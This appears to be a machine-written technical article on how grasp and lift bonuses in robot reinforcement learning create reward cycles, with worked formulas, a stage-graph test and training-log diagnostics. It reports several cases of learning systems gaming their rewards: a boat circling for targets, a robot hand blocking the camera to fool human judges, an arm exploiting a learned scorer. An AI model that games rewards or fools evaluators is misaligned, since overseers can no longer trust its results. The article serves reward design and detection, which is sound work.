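# Repeated grasp and lift bonuses in robot manipulation: how reward cycles arise and how to remove them

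## Grasp and lift bonuses, and how one can be earned twice

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that designers assign to events and situations. Roboticists use it to train robot arms and hands to pick up, carry and place objects. A reward for the finished job alone is often too rare to learn from, so designers commonly add stage bonuses, which are rewards for reaching stages along the way, such as holding the object or having lifted it. Stage bonuses usually make learning faster, but if a robot can collect one again by dropping the object and regrasping it, repeating this endlessly may earn more than finishing the task.

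### Basic terms

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated Panda arm, a common research robot with a two-fingered gripper, to pick up a cube and raise it 10 cm. At every time step the learning program receives the state, which here includes the position and orientation of the hand and the cube and the position and speed of the gripper's joints. It responds with an action, seven numbers that move and turn the hand and open or close the gripper. The simulator advances one step and returns a new state and a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. One attempt at the task is an episode, which lasts at most 200 steps in this experiment. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts it.

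The program does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, use the standard definition. For a step t in an episode that ends at step T, the return is

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

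where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, the value that Nouri and colleagues chose, a reward ten steps away counts at about 90% of its face value and a reward 60 steps away at about 55%. Small changes in γ matter a good deal. Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, a study of grasping with a four-fingered hand, set it to 0.95, at which a delay of 60 steps leaves less than 5%.

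An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, whether or not it does the task the designer had in mind. A policy that never lifts the cube to its target is therefore optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### Why designers pay for stages

The most faithful reward for the cube task would be 1 when the cube reaches its target height and 0 at all other times. But an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose random motion produces a grasp in one episode out of 100, and one in 100 of those grasps goes on to lift the cube to the target height. The policy would then receive its first reward after about 10,000 episodes, and until then an episode with a grasp would earn the same reward as one without. A bonus for grasping would give the policy a reward to learn from after about 100 episodes.

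Researchers working with quite different robots describe this difficulty in similar terms. Gudimella and colleagues say the learner has to discover the few well-rewarded action sequences among far more poorly rewarded ones. An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots with arms to carry boxes. Their paper, *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, points to bottlenecks, since a robot cannot begin to explore lifting until it can grasp. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) consider end-of-task rewards too sparse for a humanoid robot to discover how to climb onto a high platform.

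In the navigation half of their study, Nouri and colleagues trained a learner that earned 1 for reaching a goal somewhere in a four-room maze and lost 0.002 per step. After 500,000 training steps, it reached the goal in only 2% of trials on new mazes, and only when the goal was in the room where it started. Some of that failure may come from the unfamiliar layouts rather than the rarity of the reward, but we would expect this pattern from a learner that seldom got through a doorway and on to a goal.

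### Two published reward tables

For the cube task, Nouri and colleagues trained separate policies for reaching, grasping and lifting. These are the main terms of the grasp and lift rewards:

| Term | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | The gripper is within 2.5 cm of the cube and points towards it |
| Grasp success | 10 | Both finger pads touch the cube and have raised it by more than 5 mm |
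| New height | 500 per metre | The cube rises above its highest point so far in the episode while a pad touches it |
| Lift success | 5 | The cube reaches the target height |

The weight of 500 is much larger than the others, but it applies to metres. A full 10 cm lift earns at most 50 from that term, however long the robot takes and however often it goes up and down. The robot also can't earn the grasp bonus of 10 repeatedly in this design, because a successful grasp ends the grasping skill and starts the lifting skill, which has no grasp bonus.

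Foong and colleagues trained their hand to grasp a block and hold it at a goal position, as preparation for a second job with the free fingers. Their reward has these positive terms, alongside penalties for fast motion, for hitting the table and for touching the block with the wrong fingers:

| Term | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2.0 | The palm is close to the block |
| Grasp | 2.5 | The share of the chosen fingers and palm that lies within 5 cm of the block |
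| Active fingers | 7.5 | The same contact points are close to the block, with most of the pay in the last few centimetres |
| Lift | 40.0 | The block is close to its goal position |

The hand receives all four reward terms at each of the 75 steps in an episode. Despite their names, the grasp and lift terms depend only on distance. A hand that surrounds the block without gripping it earns the full grasp reward of 2.5. For the lift term, the hand earns about 21.5 per step when the block is 10 cm short of its goal and 40 when the block is at the goal.

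Weights from different tables can therefore be compared only if we know how often each term is added to the reward. *CoorDex* (2026), in which a humanoid walks up to a bottle and grabs it, also uses a weight of 500, but for its success bonus. Its reward also includes two terms worth up to 100 each per step, one for the height of a grasped bottle and one for keeping hold of it. Once the robot has held the bottle still, 5 cm up, for 1.5 seconds, these two terms add 200 per step, so three steps of holding add more than a single success bonus of 500. *FOCUS* (2026) also uses a per-step reward for lifting a cube, with a weight of 8 for grasping it and 15 for having it above 4 cm.

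### Three payment rules

Designers who write "reward for grasping" or "reward for lifting" may mean any of three rules for giving the bonus, and each rule rewards a different misbehaviour.

An entry bonus is a reward the robot receives each time it enters a stage. The robot earns 1 when it closes its gripper on the block, and nothing more while it holds the block. If it lets go and grasps the block again, it re-enters the stage and earns another 1.

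With a per-step stage reward, the robot receives the reward at every time step for as long as the stage lasts. Holding the block for 50 steps earns 50 times as much as holding it for one step, and the reward stops when the robot lets go.

An upward-movement reward is proportional to each rise of the object, with no penalty when the object comes down. It has no stages as such, but as with the entry bonus, the robot can return to where it was and keep the reward from the way up.

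The table below shows a robot that has already reached for a block and grasped it once. It lifts the block 5 cm, drops it, reaches down and grasps it again. This takes ten steps. The entry bonus is 1 per grasp, the per-step stage reward is 1 per step of holding, and the upward-movement reward is 1 per 5 cm. The first reach earns nothing under any of the three rewards.

| Event | Steps | Entry bonus | Per-step stage reward | Upward-movement reward |
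|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the block 5 cm | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Release it and let it fall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach down again | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regrasp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole loop | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Holding the block still instead | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under the entry bonus and the upward-movement reward, the robot earns 1 for completing the loop and nothing for holding still. It ends the loop where it began, with the block in its gripper at table height, so it can repeat it. This loop is a reward cycle, a sequence of states that returns to its start and earns positive total shaping reward on the way. Shaping reward is any reward that designers add to the task reward to guide learning. The best-known example of a reward cycle outside manipulation is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

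A robot can also collect the upward-movement reward repeatedly without dropping the block. If it keeps its grip and moves the block up and down by 5 cm, it earns the same 1 per round, and probably sooner, since it skips the regrasp. Wang and colleagues make this objection to any criterion that compares the current position only with the previous one, because a robot can game it by moving backward and forward. The new-height term of Nouri and colleagues and the lift term in *SkillWeaver* (2026), a system for generating robot training data, avoid the problem by rewarding only height above the previous maximum. Another remedy, potential-based shaping, subtracts reward when the block is lowered.

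Under the per-step stage reward, the loop still earns 5 in ten steps, but keeping hold of the object earns 10, so a robot that can do so gains nothing by letting go. It may instead hover, staying in a rewarded intermediate stage rather than finishing. Nouri and colleagues saw this with an earlier version of their lift reward, which was based on the cube's absolute height at each step. The learner held the cube partway up and collected reward at every step without completing the task. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, gives its completion bonuses only once for the same reason. A bulb stays in its socket once the robot has seated it, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting there until time ran out.

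Hovering is a fault only if the rewarded stage falls short of the goal. In the task of Foong and colleagues, the episode continues after success, and the robot is supposed to keep the block at the goal, where the lift term is also largest. For tasks that end at success, Gudimella and colleagues made the success bonus larger than the total reward the robot could earn by staying in the best intermediate state for the rest of the episode. That can require a very large bonus. With a reward of 1 per step and 200 steps left, it would have to exceed 200 before discounting.

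A per-step reward for motion rather than position can also bring cycling back. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) includes a task in which an arm must keep a block moving for one second. The task's success test also limits the block's acceleration, specifically to prevent the arm from succeeding by shaking the block or repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

### When a stage can recur

A robot can earn an entry bonus repeatedly only if the stage is re-enterable, meaning that the robot can leave the stage and receive the bonus again when it returns. Some designs prevent this. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), a robot hand receives a bonus for moving from an approach stage to a grasping stage. The grasping stage can lead only to success, failure or an object out of reach, each of which ends the episode,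 so the hand can earn the bonus only once per episode.

The same study gives some evidence that entry bonuses help. It compares two existing methods, one that rewards only moving between stages and one that rewards only progress within a stage. Over 1,000 simulated tasks, the stage-transition method succeeded 84% of the time and the within-stage method 71%, while the design of Li and colleagues, which combines both kinds of reward, reached 95%. On the lifting tasks, however, the within-stage method did better than the stage-transition method, 88% to 85%. The comparison is weak evidence about the reward rules alone, because the two older methods come from separate papers and may differ in other ways.

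Forbidding a return to an earlier stage causes problems because real grasps fail. When the robots of An and colleagues tried to lift a box with an unstable grip, the box often slipped and they returned to the start of the task. The researchers had deliberately allowed such backward steps during pickup and release, and the robots learned to try the grasp again. Designers usually want this behavior, so the reward must make it worthwhile to regrasp an object after an accidental drop without making it worthwhile to drop the object on purpose.

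### The running example

Consider a robot that must grasp a block and bring it to a target, under an entry bonus for grasping. Its situation has six numbers:

- Each grasp earns a bonus of 1, including every regrasp after a drop.
- Success earns 10, once, and ends the episode.
- The discount factor is γ = 0.99.
- A regrasp loop, from holding the block through dropping it to holding it again, takes 10 steps.
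- Going from a grasp to success takes 60 steps if the robot does not let go.
- After the first grasp, 200 steps remain in the episode.

Step 0 is the first grasp. The robot keeps the bonus for that grasp whatever it does next, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice. If the robot goes straight on to finish the task, it earns 10 at step 60. If it drops and regrasps the object for the rest of the episode, it earns 1 every 10 steps from step 10 to step 200, for a total of 20 without discounting.

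## How repeated collection shows up in training

Learning programs have found reward cycles in simulated cycling, robot soccer and video games. There appears to be no first-hand published report of a robot arm that learned to drop and regrasp an object for the bonus, although arms have shown several faults that look similar. A few measurements from the training logs are usually enough to distinguish these faults.

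### Documented reward cycles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, roughly half the ride brings the bicycle closer to the goal and earns reward, and the other half takes it back away without a penalty.

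Klassen simplifies the fault to a row of positions, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. Every ordinary move earns −1, and a move to the right also earns a shaping reward of 3. One move right and one move left together earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and return the bicycle to where it started. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than riding straight to the goal.

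*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced potential-based shaping, describes a soccer-playing robot trained by David Andre and Astro Teller. Because possession matters in soccer, they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. Losing contact carried no penalty, and the robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This reward resembles a grasp bonus because the robot can lose contact and regain it within moments. The evidence is thin, since Ng and colleagues heard the story privately from Andre and Teller and give it a few lines.

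OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much better documented case, a program trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they came back. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

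In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a slightly different course, such as one without the lagoon. A designer therefore can't find a reward cycle by reading the reward function alone, because the cycle also depends on how soon the targets return or, for a grasp bonus, how quickly the robot can pick the object up again.

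Their collection includes a first-hand account from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a set of training battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded the program's units for any damage to an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies regrow their shields over time, and the units lost no reward when this happened. The trained units passed up chances to destroy these enemies, waited for the shields to recover and then damaged them again.

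A bug in MineRL, a software package for training programs to play Minecraft, worked almost exactly like a grasp bonus that a robot can earn again by releasing and regrasping an object. In the diamond task, a player was supposed to earn the reward for each kind of item only once. Version 0.2.4 instead gave the furnace reward whenever the number of furnaces in the player's inventory went from 0 to 1. A player could put a furnace down, break it, collect it and earn another 32 points, as many times as they liked. A user reported the loop, and the developers prepared a fix for version 0.2.5. The bug shows how easily a once-only bonus can become repeatable, but the user didn't describe a trained program exploiting it, so it isn't evidence of how readily a learner finds such a loop.

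### Evidence from robot arms

There seem to be no first-hand reports of these loops in robot manipulation, but their absence is only weak evidence that the loops are rare. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers seldom document such incidents formally and mostly pass them on as anecdotes. A designer who sees an arm repeatedly lifting and dropping a block on the first day of training will probably change the reward and publish the version that worked.

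The closest thing in the literature to a report of repeated bonus collection is a precaution against it, the acceleration limit in *Learning from Guided Play*. Nouri and colleagues saw their robot hover, but it kept hold of the cube, so it was not grasping repeatedly.

Some experiments could not have produced a reward loop. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) trained a robot to pick up household objects, with a bonus of 1 for picking up the correct object and 2.5 for then bringing it to a resting position near the body. The gripper could not release during this skill. If the object slid off anyway, the attempt counted as a failure and the robot received a penalty of 1.

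*Galactic* (2023) is more informative because it let the robot collect the pickup bonus repeatedly. In this simulator, a wheeled robot with a suction gripper learned to fetch an object in a furnished home and carry it to a goal. It earned a reward of 5 each time it picked up the object and 10 for success. In one version of the task, it could drop the object anywhere, and the 500-step episodes left time for many regrasps. After 5 billion training steps, the robot still succeeded in 79.63% of test episodes. In a second version, the simulator ignored the drop command except close to the goal, and the success rate rose to 84.73%.

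The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of learning when to drop the object and when to stop. Deliberate regrasping might explain some of the failures in the first version, but it is impossible to tell from the success rates alone. The robot still completed the task most of the time, even though it could repeatedly collect a bonus worth half the success reward. One possible explanation is that it also earned reward for moving the object closer to the goal, which may have led it to the goal before it had regrasped often enough to discover the loop.

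### Faults that resemble a reward cycle

Writers on reward design often mention a Lego-stacking robot alongside the CoastRunners boat. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the robot was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

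The Lego robot's designers measured the stage badly, so an overturned block counted as a raised one. The robot had nothing to gain by repeating the flip, so this fault needs a different repair from the one in CoastRunners. If CoastRunners gave points for each target only once, circling in the lagoon would soon stop earning anything. A one-time reward would not fix the Lego task, because the robot could still earn it by flipping the block.

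Bad measurement also explains the behavior of a simulated robot hand that Dharna and colleagues describe. People watched video clips of the hand and judged which looked more like grasping. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

"Reward hacking" means earning reward in any way the designer did not intend, so reports of it in grasping may not involve bonuses. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) uses the term for robot hands that exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator and so learn grasps that fail on real objects.

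An arm may also stay near an object because it cannot pick it up. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes a simulated arm that approached a cube but never lifted it. Frizza tried adding a reward for closing the gripper and changing the weights of other terms. The real causes included a cube too large for the gripper, a gripper that the policy could not control, poorly simulated contact between the fingers and the cube, and jittery motion. After Frizza fixed these, the policy learned best with the original rewards. A user reports the same symptom in *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a support thread for NVIDIA's robot-training software.

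Repeating a finished stage doesn't prove that there is a reward cycle, because a robot that fails to register that it has finished a stage may repeat it without any bonus for doing so. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. In one failed trial, the model put a can in a basket on its second turn but had gone back to that subtask by the sixth. It never lifted the basket, which was the next subtask. The paper attributes such failures partly to errors in estimating task progress.

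### Diagnosing the fault from training logs

Before blaming the reward, the designer should check that the task is physically possible. Frizza moved the simulated arm by hand and found that it could not pick up the cube that way either, which suggested a problem with the simulator. If the arm can do the task, the designer should record each reward term separately at every step, along with whether the robot is holding the object, how far the gripper is open, and the object's height. The designer also needs a success test that does not depend on the shaping reward.

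Repeated collection shows up in the number of grasp bonuses per episode. In the running example, a robot that goes straight from its first grasp to the target collects one bonus. If it keeps dropping and regrasping the block until time runs out, it regrasps 20 times and collects 21 bonuses. A histogram of these counts shows how often this happens, which the average over many episodes can hide. For example, an average of three bonuses may mean that the robot regrasps twice in every episode, or that it grasps once in nine episodes out of ten and 21 times in the tenth.

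When a stage reward is given at every step, the useful measure is how often the robot enters the stage, because the number of rewards only measures how long it stays there.

A high count while the block hardly moves suggests a flickering contact signal. If the software detects a grasp from finger contact, it may register a release and a new grasp when the fingers loosen and tighten slightly. With an entry bonus, this is also a reward cycle, and it may take two steps, compared with ten for a real drop and regrasp. The soccer robot's vibration was a similar cycle.

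When a policy learns to cycle, its return rises during training while its success rate stays flat or falls. Without discounting, and including the first grasp, the cycling robot in the running example earns 21 and the successful one earns 11, so a plot of return alone would make the worse policy look better. Return and success rate also diverge when a robot hovers to collect a per-step reward. If a robot has failed to learn to grasp, its return usually levels off early and its success rate stays near zero.

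The comparison also works across episodes of a single policy. If successful episodes have no higher returns than failed ones, the policy is getting reward for something other than success. This check requires both successful and failed episodes, so it can't help with a policy that always fails.

**A plot of completion times can reveal cycling that the success rate misses.** A robot may cycle for a while and still finish the task. In the running example, it could keep regrasping until step 140, then head for the target and arrive at step 200, just within the time limit, instead of at step 60. Completion times that grow during training or cluster just before the time limit are therefore a warning, even when every episode succeeds. The plot should also include failed episodes, marked at the time limit, because otherwise it omits the worst cases.

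Plots of the gripper opening and the object's height over time can show reward cycling. With a grasp bonus, the gripper repeatedly opens, the object falls if the robot had raised it, and the gripper closes on it again after about the same interval each time. With an upward-movement reward, the height may go up and down while the gripper stays closed. If the robot hovers, both lines are nearly flat.

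When a two-fingered gripper releases an object on command, the fingers move apart before the object drops. In a slip, the object starts to move while the policy is still commanding the gripper to close, and the fingers often close on empty space before opening for another attempt.

*Grana* (2026), a study of how to score progress in long manipulation tasks, describes a genuine recovery. A robot that had completed six of nine subtasks lost the screw it was meant to insert. It spent about 19 seconds picking up a drill, bringing it to the empty hole, putting it back and reaching for the screw again. Within another ten seconds, it had regrasped the screw and inserted it. The study's count of completed subtasks stayed at six throughout the detour and rose to seven only when the screw was in. An entry bonus for grasping the screw would have been awarded twice, but the second grasp led to the completion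 of the subtask.

These are the typical patterns:

| Measurement | Cycling | Hovering in a paid stage | Honest regrasping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries into the stage per episode | Many, often as many as time allows | Usually one | One, plus one for each slip |
| Return and success during training | Return rises, success stalls or falls | Return rises, success stalls or falls | Both rise |
| Time to completion | Never, or close to the time limit | Never, or close to the time limit | Longer in episodes with a slip |
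| Gripper and object | Regular releases, or regular rises and falls in a closed gripper | Almost no movement | Irregular drops, followed by a new attempt at the task |
| Drops as training continues | More frequent | Rare | Less frequent |

The last row helps if a policy learns to hold the block so loosely that it keeps slipping out, because each drop may then look like an accident in the traces. Accidental slips should become rarer as the robot's grip improves, whereas drops learned for the bonus should become more common. If the trend is unclear, the designer can retrain the policy with the bonus limited to the first grasp of each episode and everything else unchanged, ideally from several random starting points because training runs vary. If the frequent drops disappear, the repeated bonus was probably causing them; otherwise, the grip or the simulator is the more likely cause.

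## Calculating whether dropping and regrasping pays

A designer can calculate before training whether a robot would get more reward by dropping and regrasping the object than by finishing the task. The calculation uses the entry bonus (b = 1 in the running example), the number of steps in one regrasp loop (k = 10), the success reward (R = 10), the number of steps from a grasp to success (n = 60) and the discount factor (γ = 0.99).

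### The value of an endless loop

Suppose the robot grasps the block at step 0, then drops and regrasps it for ever. It earns b at step 0, again at step k, again at step 2k and so on, so its return is

L = b + bγ^k + bγ^(2k) + bγ^(3k) + …

After one loop the robot is holding the block again, with the same endless series ahead of it, delayed by k steps. So L = b + γ^k·L, which gives

L = b / (1 − γ^k)

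A robot that grasps once and finishes n steps later earns

b + Rγ^n

In the running example, γ^10 is about 0.904, so the loop is worth 1/0.0956, or about 10.5. Since γ^60 is about 0.547, finishing is worth 1 + 5.47, or about 6.5. An optimal policy would therefore keep dropping and regrasping the block, even though the reward for one success is ten times the bonus for one grasp.

### The break-even bonus

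Setting the two values equal and solving for b gives the bonus at which looping and finishing are worth the same:

b = Rγ^n(1 − γ^k) / γ^k

In the running example this is about 0.58. Any larger bonus makes the loop worthwhile.

The formula comes from comparing a single detour with finishing directly. If the robot drops and regrasps the block once before finishing, it earns an extra bonus ten steps from now, worth 0.90 after discounting. But success also comes ten steps later, which lowers its value from 5.47 to 4.95, a loss of 0.52, so the detour gains 0.38 overall. After the regrasp, the robot faces the same choice again. With discounting and no time limit, the best plan is therefore to keep regrasping forever if one detour raises the return, and to finish at once otherwise.

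The break-even bonus changes a good deal with the details of the task:

| Change to the running example | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Success reward of 20 instead of 10 | 1.16 |
| Loop of 2 steps instead of 10 | 0.11 |
| 10 steps from grasp to success instead of 60 | 0.96 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.31 |
| γ = 0.98 | 0.67 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.09 |

A flickering contact signal can produce a two-step loop, which makes even a small bonus dangerous. The row for 10 steps to success also applies to a robot that has already carried the block most of the way. With a bonus of 1, such a robot still gains slightly by letting go if it can regrasp in ten steps and is then no further from the target.

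Lowering the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the value of later bonuses but also that of the success reward, which is further away. With these loop and task lengths, the break-even bonus peaks at about 0.67, near γ = 0.98. A bonus of 1 is above that, so at every discount factor the loop earns a higher return than finishing the task.

These figures are for a robot that never fails. Suppose each regrasp works with probability p, and a failed one knocks the block out of reach and ends all further reward. The loop is then worth b/(1 − pγ^k), which is less than the value of finishing when p is below about 0.93. If p is 0.9, the loop is worth 5.4. Finishing is worth 6.5 if the robot always succeeds, but only 4.8 if it succeeds on 70% of its attempts. A policy that has learned to grasp reliably but not yet to carry may therefore collect more reward by looping, even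 if a fully trained policy would not.

### Looping first and finishing later

Without discounting, the break-even bonus is zero. A success reward of 10 is worth 10 whenever it arrives, so a detour does not reduce the return from success as long as enough time remains to finish afterwards. Any positive bonus that the robot can collect again then makes the detour worthwhile.

With 200 steps left after the first grasp, the robot in the running example has three main plans. The returns below include the bonus for the first grasp.

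| Plan | Grasp bonuses | Success | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | Step 60 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Loop throughout | 21 | Never | 21 | 9.2 |
| Loop until step 140, then finish | 15 | Step 200 | 25 | 9.5 |

If the policy has information about how much time is left, the best plan wastes 140 steps on dropping and regrasping but still succeeds in every episode. Discounting narrows this plan's lead over regrasping for the whole episode but does not remove it. Discounted to step 0, the late success is worth 1.34, and the six regrasps that the robot gives up for it are worth 1.05.

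A policy's success rate can even improve while the policy learns to exploit its reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, because Robometer scored them almost as highly as successful ones. These successes and failures were separate attempts. A looping robot can exploit the bonus and succeed in the same episode, which makes the exploit even harder to detect from the success rate.

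Without discounting, raising the success reward can make the robot finish the task but doesn't stop it from regrasping first. The rule that Gudimella and colleagues used against hovering would here call for a success reward above 20, the value of the 20 remaining regrasps. With a reward of 21, finishing at once earns 22 and looping throughout earns 21, but looping for 140 steps and then finishing earns 36. With γ = 0.99, delaying success reduces its discounted value, and a success reward above about 17.3 is enough to make finishing at once the best plan.

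A penalty for every time step also discourages delay. Without discounting, an extra loop of k steps increases the total reward only if the bonus exceeds k times the penalty, so in the running example a penalty above 0.1 per step removes the gain. Removing the gain from a two-step flicker would require a penalty above 0.5. In Klassen's simplified bicycle example, the penalty of 1 per move was too small to cancel the shaping reward.

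### Finding loops with a stage graph

The formulas work only for loops that the designer has already thought of. With several bonuses and penalties, it is safer to draw the stages as a graph and check every loop in it. Some robot experiments already use *reward machines*, which are a way of writing rewards as such graphs. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* reports that, on long tasks, a learner using them needed about a sixth as much training as a standard learner with dense shaping.

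For grasping and lifting, the graph needs three nodes: free, held and lifted. Each arrow between them is a transition the robot can make, with its shaping reward written beside it. Suppose the designer pays 1 for grasping and 2 for lifting, and considers two sets of penalties:

| Transition | Bonuses only | Penalty for letting go | Penalty for every step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to held (grasp) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
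| Held to lifted (raise) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Held to free (release) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lifted to held (lower) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Lifted to free (drop) | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The designer then adds up the rewards around each loop:

| Loop | Bonuses only | Penalty for letting go | Penalty for every step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, release | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise, lower | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grasp, raise, drop | 3 | 2 | −1 |

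The penalty for letting go fixes the most obvious loop, grasping and releasing, but not the other two. The robot can keep its grip and repeatedly raise and lower the block past the height at which it counts as lifted. It can also lift the block before dropping it, which earns 3 in bonuses for a penalty of 1. In the last design, none of the three loops has a positive sum. Any longer route back to the starting stage is made up of these loops, so its sum can't be positive either.

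A per-step stage reward goes on an arrow from a stage to itself. If the robot earns 1 for each step it holds the block, the arrow from held to held has a reward of 1, and the test flags it as a positive loop. This loop leads to hovering, where the robot keeps holding the block to collect the reward.

Two states must have separate nodes if the reward changes between them. For example, if the robot earns reward for each centimetre of upward movement, a graph with a single "lifted" node does not show the loop in which the robot raises and lowers the block while keeping it lifted. If the robot can earn a bonus only once, the graph needs one node for holding the block before the robot has earned the bonus and another for holding it afterwards.

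### Why a potential rules out positive loops

There is a way to certify that a graph has no positive loop without listing them all. The designer looks for a potential Φ, a number for each stage, that satisfies

F ≤ Φ(next) − Φ(current)

on every transition, where F is the shaping reward. The last design above passes with potentials of 0 for free, 1 for held and 3 for lifted. Dropping a lifted block, for example, earns −4, which is less than 0 − 3.

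If such a potential exists, no loop can have a positive total shaping reward. Summing the inequality around a loop gives that total on the left and zero on the right, because each stage's potential is added once and subtracted once.

Conversely, if no loop has positive total reward, a Φ that satisfies the inequality exists. Let Φ of each stage be the largest total reward on any path that ends there, counting a path with no transitions as zero. This maximum is finite because going round a loop never increases the total. Adding any transition to the best path to its current stage gives a path to the next stage, so Φ(next) is at least Φ(current) + F.

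Demaine and Leiserson (2005), in *Shortest Paths II*, an MIT lecture, prove the same result for path lengths, where the forbidden loops have negative total length. Reversing the sign of every reward turns one problem into the other. Their lecture also covers the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which either finds a suitable potential or shows that a loop exists. For rewards, it works as follows:

1. Set Φ to 0 for every stage.
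2. Go through the list of transitions. Wherever Φ(current) + F is greater than Φ(next), raise Φ(next) to that sum.
3. Repeat this pass until the number of passes is one less than the number of stages.
4. Make one more pass. If any potential still rises, the graph has a positive loop. Otherwise, the potentials satisfy the inequality.

The number of passes is enough because, without positive loops, some highest-reward path to each stage visits no stage twice. With three stages, such a path has at most two transitions, and each pass accounts for at least one more transition.

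In the last design, the first pass raises the potential of the held stage to 1 and that of the lifted stage to 3, and later passes change nothing. With bonuses only, and with the transitions taken in the table's order, the potential of the free stage is 3 after the first pass, 6 after the second and 9 after the third. If the program also records which transition last raised each stage's potential, the designer can trace these records back to find the loop. A designer can check three stages by hand, but the number of possible loops grows quickly with the number of stages, whereas each pass goes through the list of transitions only once.

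A stricter condition is that the rewards around every loop sum to exactly zero. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this condition for software agents that inspect a series of images and earn reward for progress on a checklist of subgoals. They proved that if a reward depends only on progress before and after a step, every loop sums to zero if and only if the reward equals h(after) − h(before) for some function h. They define h at each level of progress as the reward for going from zero to that level. Since the rewards for going from zero to one level, then to another, and back to zero must sum to zero, the reward for the middle move must equal the difference in h between the two levels.

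Their paper also compares this with rewarding the current level of progress at every step. With that reward, an agent that has completed every subgoal except the final answer can collect more by never answering than by working steadily to the end, if the episode is long enough and the answer counts for less than half the total. In their experiment, agents trained on changes in progress had a task completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher than agents trained on its current level. The difference is modest, and the tasks involve no robot, but its direction agrees with the proof.

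### What the graph test leaves open

The loop sums above ignore discounting, so a loop that sums to zero can still yield a net reward. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for grasping and a penalty of 1 for releasing five steps later, the penalty is worth only 0.95 at the time of the grasp, and each loop leaves a net gain of about 0.05.

The graph test can also report a positive loop when the agent gains nothing from repeating it. *Reward Machines* (2020) has an example in which an agent fetches coffee, with γ = 0.9 and a potential-based shaping reward. The agent earns 0.09 for each step it waits before getting the coffee, so the test would report a positive loop. Waiting forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in shaping reward, but getting the coffee and delivering it in the next two steps is also worth 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

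*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that potential-based shaping adds a total of γ^T·Φ(end) − Φ(start) over a path of T steps. This total depends on the path's length as well as its start and end states. Two finite paths between the same states are therefore guaranteed the same total only if they take the same number of steps.

Putting γ into the inequality doesn't improve the test, because any bounded reward satisfies F ≤ γΦ(next) − Φ(current) if Φ is the same large negative number for every stage. It is more practical to find suspicious loops with the undiscounted sums, then use the discounted formulas to check whether repeating those loops increases the return.

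A reward design with no profitable loops can still change which policy is best. In the design that penalizes every step back, the robot loses about 1 unit of reward whenever it lifts the block, drops it and grasps it again. Suppose the fastest way to finish is to lift the block over a barrier, drop it and regrasp it from a better angle, so that the robot succeeds at step 60 instead of step 70. Finishing 10 steps sooner is worth only 0.52, so the penalty makes the robot take the slower route.

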